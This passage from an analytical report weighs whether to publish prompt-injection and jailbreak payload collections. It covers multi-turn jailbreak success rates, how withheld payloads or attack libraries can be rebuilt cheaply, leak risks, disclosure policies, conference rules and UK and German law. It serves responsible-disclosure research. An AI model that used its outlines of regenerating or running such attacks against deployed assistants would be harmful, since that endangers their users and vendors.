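Rates can help attackers too. The paper names the nine products and explains the technique, and it came out before every vendor had been notified. Although it withholds the payloads, an attacker who reads it still learns what kind of injection to write and which products it is most likely to work on. Leaving out the products' names until every vendor had been notified would have protected users better, and researchers could still have judged the technique.

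A success rate also depends heavily on the definition of success. In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) held long jailbreak conversations with six leading models and scored them by two standards. The attacks succeeded 97.6–100% of the time by the looser standard and 66.7–78.6% of the time by the stricter one, which requires a complete answer with real operational detail. A reader with only one of these figures and no transcripts could not work out the other.

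Well-chosen aggregates can still help with a repair. Shen and colleagues divide each conversation into phases and stopped some attacks early. Attacks limited to the opening phases succeeded about 29–36% of the time by the looser standard, while those that continued into the later phases succeeded 97.6% of the time. A developer could respond by watching long conversations more closely, without having seen any of the attacks. (Shen and colleagues suggest the general direction but did not test a defence.)

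The AMT-X paper reports more than rates, however. A footnote links to a reference implementation, so a reader with access to a suitable model can rerun the conversations. Anyone who wants to release only aggregates has to withhold the attack program as well as its output.

### Promises and releases

The table lists the seven projects, how far each release had got by its developers' own account, and the easiest way round any restriction.

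| Project | Choice | Stage reached | Easiest way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIMiner | Open code | Available according to the abstract, still to come according to the ethics section | None needed |
| RedCodeAgent | Code without the successful prompts and memory | Code and data available | Run the code and let it build a new memory |
| Inpainting | Code without the prompts | Code available, after contact with providers | Run the code |
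| Slingshot | Full transcripts for open-weight models only | Release to follow contact with providers | Try the open-weight transcripts on commercial models |
| DeFuse | Delay, then access on request | Vendor notification unfinished | Rebuild the generator from its description |
| Promptfoo | Some generators on its servers only | In use | Save the attacks that the server returns |
| AMT-X | Success rates and a reference implementation | Implementation available | None needed |

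Several of these statements are unclear. Wang and colleagues describe the release of PIMiner's code in the present tense in one place and the future tense in another. They don't mention the strategy library in either place, though it is the part an attacker could use most quickly.

Nellessen and Kachman say in their introduction that they will release the trained attacker, the code and the evaluation logs. Later they say they will withhold the strings that worked against commercial services. The logs of the Gemini tests would contain those strings, so the researchers can do both only if they remove the strings from the logs before releasing them.

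A team that plans to rely on any of these releases should check the project's repository for the files it needs. It should also request restricted files early, because it can only find out whether a request procedure works by using it.

### Regenerating what the owner withheld

Withholding payloads protects people only if attackers can't use the material the owner released to write new ones that work equally well on the same targets.

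The Inpainting researchers give a simple formula for this. If a share α of the generated prompts works on a target, the chance that at least one of *N* prompts works is

1 − (1 − α)^*N*

If one prompt in 50 works, an attacker who generates 100 has an 87% chance of at least one success. The researchers generated 2,000 per request in their main tests. The model they used is free to download, and the paper lists the settings. They write that there is no major hurdle to implementing the method once the idea is known, and they use this as an argument for publishing it. It's an equally good reason to doubt that keeping the prompts secret achieves much, although secrecy surely stops many people who could paste a prompt into a chatbot but couldn't run a diffusion model.

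One of Guo and colleagues' experiments incidentally tests the value of their restriction on RedCodeAgent's attack records. The program succeeded on 70.86% of 810 tasks when it started with 36 records of successful attacks in its memory, and on 72.47% when it started with an empty memory. An outsider running the released code without those records would therefore have done no worse. The memory itself is useful, because switching it off entirely cut the success rate by about nine percentage points in a separate comparison, but the program quickly refills it. About 91% of the successful attacks took no more than four steps.

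A full run produces almost 600 successes, so the experiment's 36 records may be too few to show how useful the complete memory is. Even so, most of the restricted prompts probably add little. The unmodified requests, which come from an earlier benchmark, already worked on 55.46% of the tasks. There were only 82 tasks, out of 810, where RedCodeAgent succeeded and every other method in the comparison failed. Guo and colleagues could have restricted the prompts for those 82 tasks and released the rest, so that outsiders could check most of the results.

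A trained attacker costs slightly more to reproduce than a memory. Nellessen and Kachman used 156 hours on an A100 graphics processor, which comes to $312 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. If they release the trained attacker as planned, anyone could use it to write new strings for Gemini without paying that. Withholding the old strings would then matter only if Google had strengthened Gemini in the meantime.

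PIMiner's library is even cheaper to build. Wang and colleagues used eight combinations of model and test set, each with 20 tasks and up to ten attempts per task, for at most 1,600 attempts. They put the cost of querying the target models at about $20, assuming the user already subscribes to the model that writes the attacks. If the code were published and the library withheld, an attacker with that subscription could therefore rebuild the library for about $20, after some waiting.

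These cases suggest that an owner who publishes a working attack program has usually given away its payloads too. The exceptions are payloads that depend on something outsiders lack, such as tests a company wrote around the internal workings of its own application. Payloads written by skilled people may also be hard to match, because no released method explains how they were found.

Before restricting access to payloads, an owner can test whether doing so would hinder attackers. They can give a colleague from another team everything they plan to publish, a day to work and a budget of $100, and ask them to attack the targets that the withheld payloads broke. If the colleague breaks most of them, the restriction will mainly inconvenience honest researchers. If the colleague breaks few, the payloads are worth protecting.

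### When somebody copies a restricted collection

A restricted collection can leak through a stolen laptop, a careless upload or a recipient who never meant to keep the agreement. The best evidence comes from ordinary software, where attackers obtained both Cobalt Strike and FireEye's tools despite restrictions.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of copies. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the collection in any year, independently of the others. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10%. With 50, it is 39% in one year and 78% over three years. The 1% is invented, but the pattern holds for any similar figure. If the owner approves every reasonable request, the collection will eventually become public, at a time the owner did not choose.

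The owner of a collection can reduce the risk of leaks by setting a date for recipients to delete the files and by giving each applicant only the part they need. The owner can also put a few unique entries, such as test strings, in each copy. If one of them turns up in public, the owner knows whose copy leaked. A thief can defeat this by having a language model reword every payload, so some of the unique entries should differ in their goal as well as their wording.

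Tracing a leak doesn't undo it. An agreement may give the owner grounds to sue, as Fortra's licence did, but few research groups have the money or the lawyers. The most useful preparation is to have a response ready, as FireEye did when it published detection rules with its announcement of the theft. An owner of payloads can keep a list of the affected vendors with a contact at each, and a set of examples with harmless goals to send to makers of detectors.

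A leak of last year's fixed payloads may do little harm, but a leaked generator or strategy library stays useful to attackers for longer, so its owner should limit the number of copies more strictly from the start.

Once a restricted collection has leaked and is circulating among attackers, the restriction affects only the people who respect it. The owner should tell the vendors at once, give them a short time to respond, and then consider releasing the collection openly. Otherwise attackers will have the payloads while most of the developers who need to test against them still have to apply for access.

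## Proposed rules for deciding what to publish

PIMiner, RedCodeAgent and DeFuse each set their own terms of release. Several people have proposed general rules that could make such decisions more consistent. Only one proposal, from a small research project, is about collections of attacks. The others concern AI research, AI models or security papers in general, so the owner of a payload collection has to adapt them.

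### Publishing patterns without prompts

The Failure-First project has catalogued 82 jailbreak techniques and recorded 132,416 results from tests on 190 models. Its *Should We Publish AI Attacks We Discover?* says the project publishes the structure of an attack and keeps the prompts private. For example, the project would report that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful request, but would not print a five-turn sequence that works 73% of the time against a named model. Its policy page, *Our Commitment*, says without exception that the project publishes no working exploits, attack prompts or step-by-step instructions, and that it tells vendors about specific weaknesses before it tells the public.

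Failure-First also scores each finding on five points before publication: whether the technique is already public, how detailed the description is, whether it could enable automated attacks at scale, whether its value to defenders justifies the risk, and whether defenders can act on it. The lead researcher then has to answer three more questions. Would publication create a capability for harm that isn't already public (the marginal uplift)? If so, would the benefit to defenders be greater? What is the least the project could disclose and still help them? These are good questions, but the article gives no weights or cut-off for the scores, so two people could score the same payload and reach opposite decisions.

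The project's hardest case was a program that rewrites attack prompts in seven ways and keeps the most effective versions. It produced 39 attacks over four generations. The researchers published the finding that these attacks tended to combine strict formatting demands with appeals to institutional authority, but withheld the code and the starting prompts. They argue that the finding doesn't meaningfully help an attacker who could build a similar program.

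A description of a prompt-injection technique may help an attacker who couldn't build a payload alone, since a language model can write injections from a short description, as SIR's attacker model did. A rule that always allows descriptions and always forbids payloads can therefore get the priorities backwards, by withholding a payload that anyone can already download and releasing the description of a technique that nobody has seen before.

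The policy is also hard to reconcile with the project's promise of transparency. Failure-First says its datasets and tools are open source so that other researchers can verify its findings, but it keeps the operational details in a private repository, and researchers cannot recheck a prompt's success rate without the prompt.

### Caution in proportion to novelty

*Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations to researchers, their managers, and conferences and journals. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil-society groups, published it. Its rule of thumb is that researchers should consider possible harm in proportion to what their work adds. A minor advance needs only a short statement citing an earlier discussion of the risks, while a major one needs a full discussion of the new capability. The paper also recommends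 that researchers report how much computing power they used, partly so that readers know how much an attacker would need to repeat the work.

The white paper recommends separating the review of a paper's quality from the decision on whether it is too dangerous to publish. Ordinary reviewers would check only that the researchers had thought seriously about the consequences. A second group, with more varied expertise, would decide whether to restrict anything. This group should not rely only on the risks the researchers list, or researchers will learn to leave out the worst ones. It could ask for redactions, a staged release, or code shared only with vetted people. The Partnership on AI wants to reserve these measures for rare cases because it thinks publishing as widely as possible is the responsible choice for most research.

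A payload's owner can easily apply the proportionality rule, but can also abuse it. The Partnership on AI admits that researchers may understate their contribution to avoid the extra work. For example, a team with a new injection technique could describe it as a variation on an old one. The white paper's only direct advice on attack research, given in a footnote, is that researchers should be able to warn others of a weakness without giving malicious users an easy means of attack, but it offers no method for doing this.

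It's also unclear how much authority a review group would have. The Partnership on AI suggests exploring a body like the US advisory board on biosecurity. That board once recommended redacting parts of some research but reversed its decision after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody found out whether the researchers would have complied.

### Lending a tool without giving it away

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues that withholding selected information is a poor way to control a dual-use technology, because no amount of information is enough for the beneficial uses but too little for the harmful ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users couldn't generate text until they found substitute code online, and then they had full use of the chatbot.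 Whoever releases information also can't take it back or stop recipients from passing it on.

Shevlane's alternative is to keep an AI model on a server, where its owner decides who may use it and for what. The owner also prevents users from copying or altering the model to escape those limits. He compares this to the way laboratories that make DNA screen each order for dangerous sequences.

His argument is about trained models and applies less well to payloads. People can use a model without seeing its weights, but a payload has no effect until it reaches the target, where the target's owner can read it. Suppose a server runs a restricted collection against a customer's assistant and returns only the number of successes. A customer who logs everything the assistant receives now has the payloads. The server's operator can require proof that the customer owns the assistant, which prevents attacks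 on strangers but not copying. Structured access therefore suits a payload generator better than a fixed collection, and it can't protect texts that are already public.

Shevlane recognises that many academic groups can't afford to run such a service. He suggests a shared hub that would hold models from many owners and employ experts to decide who can use each one. A hub for payload generators would help a university group whose grant is about to end, but it would be an attractive target for thieves.

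### What conferences require

Researchers who want to present their work at a conference have to follow its rules as well as their own judgement about what to publish. USENIX favours release in its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for a leading security symposium in August 2027. Every paper must have an "Open Science" appendix that explains how to get the code and data or why they aren't available. If authors submit material that can be made public, USENIX will accept their paper only on condition that they publish that material.

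"Adversarial risk" is one of the accepted reasons for keeping material private. Authors should still give the material to reviewers if they can, and the reviewers must keep it confidential. This is sensible for payloads, because someone independent can at least check that they exist and look plausible. The rules for the 2026 symposium gave zero-day exploits as an example of what authors might withhold, but USENIX still expected them to share the rest.

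For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages authors to include an ethics appendix but no longer requires one, though it can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. It refers authors to its 2026 ethics guidelines, in which it expects researchers to report vulnerabilities to the responsible party as soon as they discover them. USENIX may reject a paper if its authors submit it before reporting the flaw and have no convincing reason for the delay. It also warns researchers against assuming that a practice is acceptable because earlier papers used it, so a team can't justify releasing its payloads simply by pointing to the many payload datasets already online.

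The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another leading conference, has nearly the opposite requirements for 2027. It requires an ethics statement, and an ethics committee can recommend rejecting a paper, but it only strongly encourages releasing code and data. Authors must report vulnerabilities before the deadline for answering reviewers, and those who present a new kind of attack must discuss how people could use it for harm. AsiaCCS's *Call for Papers* requires an open-science appendix for every paper, but an ethics appendix only for papers that may raise concerns.

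Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers from the four top security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. They found that ethics rules differ between the conferences, and interviewees complained that the rules change from year to year. When USENIX first required an ethics section, for 2025, it rejected more than 20% of first-round papers, mainly because the section was missing. Several interviewees warned that too many rules would encourage researchers to merely comply, for example by having a language model write the section.

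NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required a statement of broader impacts in 2020 and introduced a checklist in 2021. In the 2025 checklist, it also asked authors what safeguards they had for data or models with a high risk of misuse. Its examples were language models, image generators and datasets scraped from the web, so authors had to decide for themselves whether a payload collection counted as high-risk.

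### The case against withholding

The best argument for publishing payloads is that others need them to check the results, especially when an automatic judge decided which attacks succeeded. Confidential review helps, but a few reviewers with a deadline are no substitute for a rival laboratory trying to prove a claim wrong. A long embargo is also a problem because the hosted models in the study may be withdrawn before anyone can repeat the tests.

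Another objection is that restrictions favour large firms. A large vendor has its own testers and receives private reports about its products, while a small developer may have neither. Vetting also tends to reward applicants with a well-known employer. The Partnership on AI points out that outsiders find it hard to tell a genuine safety concern from a company's wish to protect its intellectual property. The same difficulty arises with any security company that withholds its best payloads and sells tests based on them.

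Shevlane answers the charge that his proposal concentrates power by arguing that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules, and that giving everyone a technology doesn't necessarily make power more equal. His example is handcuffs, which anyone can buy even though the police still make the arrests. The first point is sound, though no such body yet exists for payloads. The handcuffs example is less convincing here because a lone attacker needs no special authority to use a payload, and a small developer can use the same payload to test a product, so both benefit from free access.

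The third objection is that secrecy hides weak defences. Failure-First gave eight of the ten AI providers it assessed its worst rating for resistance to attack, and it suspects that many had never faced systematic testing. These are the project's own ratings, but the concern is reasonable, since a vendor has less reason to improve if its customers don't know about the problem. Still, customers mostly need to know which product is weak and what an attacker could make it do, and researchers can publish that without the payloads.

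People who favour publication also argue that attackers already know the techniques. This is true of a famous jailbreak from 2022, and it is a good argument for releasing old payloads. But attackers may not know a jailbreak that a team discovered last week, so the argument can't justify releasing a whole collection without checking what is in it.

### Criminal law in Britain and Germany

The proposals above are voluntary, and conference rules bind only those who submit papers. Criminal law applies to everyone, and several countries prohibit supplying tools for computer crime.

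Many of these laws follow Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 international treaty on cybercrime. The article requires countries to criminalise producing or distributing a device, including a computer program, designed or adapted mainly for offences such as illegal access to computers or interference with data. It also covers passwords, access codes and "similar data" that give access to a computer system. In both cases, the person must intend the item to be used for such an offence. Paragraph 2 excludes items made or shared for other purposes, such as authorised testing or protecting a computer system. Countries can opt out of parts of the article.

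A text file of payloads isn't obviously a "device". A prosecutor might argue that a payload that makes an assistant hand over files works like an access code, but a sentence in plain English is very different from a password. National laws are clearer on this, but they vary by country.

Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to any "article", which includes any program or data in electronic form. A text file is data, so the section can apply to payloads. It contains three offences:

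- making, adapting, supplying or offering an article with the intention that somebody will use it to commit or help commit a computer offence
- supplying or offering an article in the belief that somebody is likely to use it that way
- obtaining an article with the intention of using it that way, or in order to supply it for such use

Publishers should be most concerned about the offence of supplying an article in the belief that somebody is likely to misuse it, because it doesn't require any wish to help criminals. Suppose a researcher posts a working attack on a named product and writes in an email that criminals will probably use it within days. The researcher's motive may be good, but the email is evidence that they believed misuse was likely. The section has no express exemption for security research, unlike Article 6. Sending the same payload privately to the vendor is much safer, because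 the researcher has every reason to expect the vendor to use it to fix the product.

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code is narrower. It punishes people who, in preparation for spying on or intercepting data, make or distribute passwords or other security codes, or programs whose purpose is to commit such an offence. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that a program isn't covered merely because criminals could use it. Someone must have written or altered it intending to use it for such an offence, which excludes most dual-use tools.

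A plain-text payload is probably not a computer program under section 202c of the German Criminal Code, though a lawyer might argue that text works like one if it makes a model carry out a series of actions. A scanner or generator is clearly a program, but a defensive purpose should protect its developer. The clearest legal risk in a payload collection may be a reply that contains a live password. Removing such secrets, which is good practice anyway, avoids the problem.

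Both laws also depend on whether the attack itself would be a crime. An injection that makes a stranger's assistant forward private email looks much like unauthorised access. A jailbreak is harder to classify, because the user has permission to use the model and only gets it to say something its developer forbids. The underlying German offence also requires the attacker to overcome special protection for the data, and an instruction in a system prompt may not count as protection. A publisher whose collection works on someone else's unpatched product should consult a lawyer in each country concerned.

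### GitHub and Hugging Face

Even if publishing a payload collection is legal, the owner of the website hosting it can remove it. In March 2021 GitHub took down a researcher's exploit for flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server, while criminals were attacking the same flaws. Some researchers complained that GitHub was protecting Microsoft, its owner. GitHub rewrote its policy a few months later.

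The revised policy explicitly allows dual-use material, including research on exploits, and GitHub says it will assume that people post it with good intentions. The policy forbids using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malware from it. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may also restrict dual-use material, usually by requiring people to log in to see it, and will remove it only as a last resort. An ordinary payload library is acceptable under this policy, as the number of them on the site suggests.

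Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and datasets, prohibits malicious code in its content policy. A list of injection texts is not obviously code, so whether the site allows one depends largely on how moderators interpret the rule and how the owner describes the list. Owners can easily restrict access to a dataset by requiring users to identify themselves and wait for approval before downloading it, but they still have to decide whom to approve.

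Both companies can change their policies at any time, so an owner should read the current version before uploading anything and keep a copy of the uploaded material elsewhere in case the site removes it.

### A collection of 500 payloads

Suppose a team wants to publish a paper about 500 payloads. Of these, 320 are already public, and 130 are the team's own rewordings of public techniques. Another 40 work against a named email assistant whose vendor hasn't yet fixed the vulnerability. The remaining 10 use a new technique. None of the proposals covers such a collection, so the table gives the most natural reading of each.

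| Proposal | 320 public texts | 130 rewordings | 40 attacks on the assistant | 10 with a new technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-First | Withhold the texts | Withhold the texts, describe the patterns | Tell the vendor, then describe the pattern | Describe the technique, withhold the texts |
| Partnership on AI | Release, citing earlier discussions of risk | Release with a short statement | Separate risk review, then redact or delay | Full discussion and separate risk review |
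| Shevlane | Restriction is useless | Restriction achieves little | Keep the texts private | Let approved users run tests on a server |
| USENIX | Release | Release | Report to the vendor, then withhold for adversarial risk | Report to affected vendors, then release or justify withholding |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Release encouraged | Release encouraged | Report before the rebuttal deadline | Discuss harmful uses, release encouraged |

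The proposals mostly agree about the 40 attacks on the email assistant. None favours publishing the texts now, and all except Shevlane's, which doesn't deal with reporting, would have the team inform the vendor or allow time for it. UK law also weighs against publishing the texts, because the team may well believe that somebody will misuse them.

The team has to remove the texts of the 40 payloads as well as the product's name. If only these 40 work on the assistant, an attacker who tries all 500 in random order will need about 12 tries on average to find one that works, since (500 + 1)/(40 + 1) is 12.2. An attacker with an account on the assistant can make 12 tries in a few minutes.

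The policies conflict most sharply over the 320 public texts and 130 rewordings. Failure-First's policy would keep all 450 private, while USENIX would expect the team to release them as a condition of acceptance. The project's own scoring questions favour release, because the techniques are already public and another copy creates no new capability. The team should follow those questions instead of the blanket rule. It can publish the public texts at once, with a note of where each came from, and the rewordings after checking that they don't work much better than the originals.

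The proposals differ most on the 10 new payloads. Failure-First would describe the technique and withhold the texts. A Partnership on AI review might allow full publication, since the white paper treats restrictions as exceptional, while Shevlane would prefer that nobody outside the team received the texts. Under USENIX's rules, the decision would depend on how the team explained the risk. None of these quite suits prompt injection, where a clear description may be nearly as useful to an attacker as the payload.

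The team should send the 10 payloads and a description of the technique to every affected vendor, and give the payloads to the reviewers in confidence. It should also delay the public description until the vendors have had an agreed time to respond. The first version of the paper can report success rates, the kind of harm, and any defence that works without knowledge of the technique, such as requiring the user to confirm each email.

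This plan releases 450 of the 500 payloads, but that 90% overstates how useful the release is. The other 50 are probably the reason for writing the paper, so readers can't check the results they care about most. Setting a fixed date for releasing the rest would reduce this problem.

### Facts that would change the decision

A rewording that works where the original fails deserves the same caution as a new payload. To check for this, the team can run each original and its rewording 20 times on the same current model. If the original never works and the rewording works eight times, the rewording isn't a trivial variation. The team should repeat the test for any such pair, because a few large differences will appear by chance among 130 comparisons.

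Some of the 40 texts are already public, and for those the secret is that they work on this assistant. The team can leave them in the public collection and withhold the record of what they broke.

If the vendor repairs the assistant, and the 40 texts and reworded versions of them all fail against it, the team can release the texts. It should mix them into the main collection without a label, because a separate file added after the repair would show attackers which texts to try on other assistants. If the vendor refuses to act, the team should warn users about the weakness by an agreed date but need not publish the texts.

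If attackers are already using a technique, the team should publish signs of the attack and ways to limit the damage, even if vendors haven't finished their fixes. Secrecy protects fewer people at that point, and defenders immediately need a way to recognise the attacks.

If the new technique works only on old or weak models, and an attacker could break the same models with public payloads, the 10 texts add little and the team can publish them. If the technique works on the most resistant models available, the team should expect it to work on many others and hold it back for longer.

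If a skilled colleague can recreate the 10 payloads from the draft paper within a day, the team has to decide whether to shorten the description or publish everything together. If the colleague can't, the team can publish the description earlier and withhold only the payload texts.
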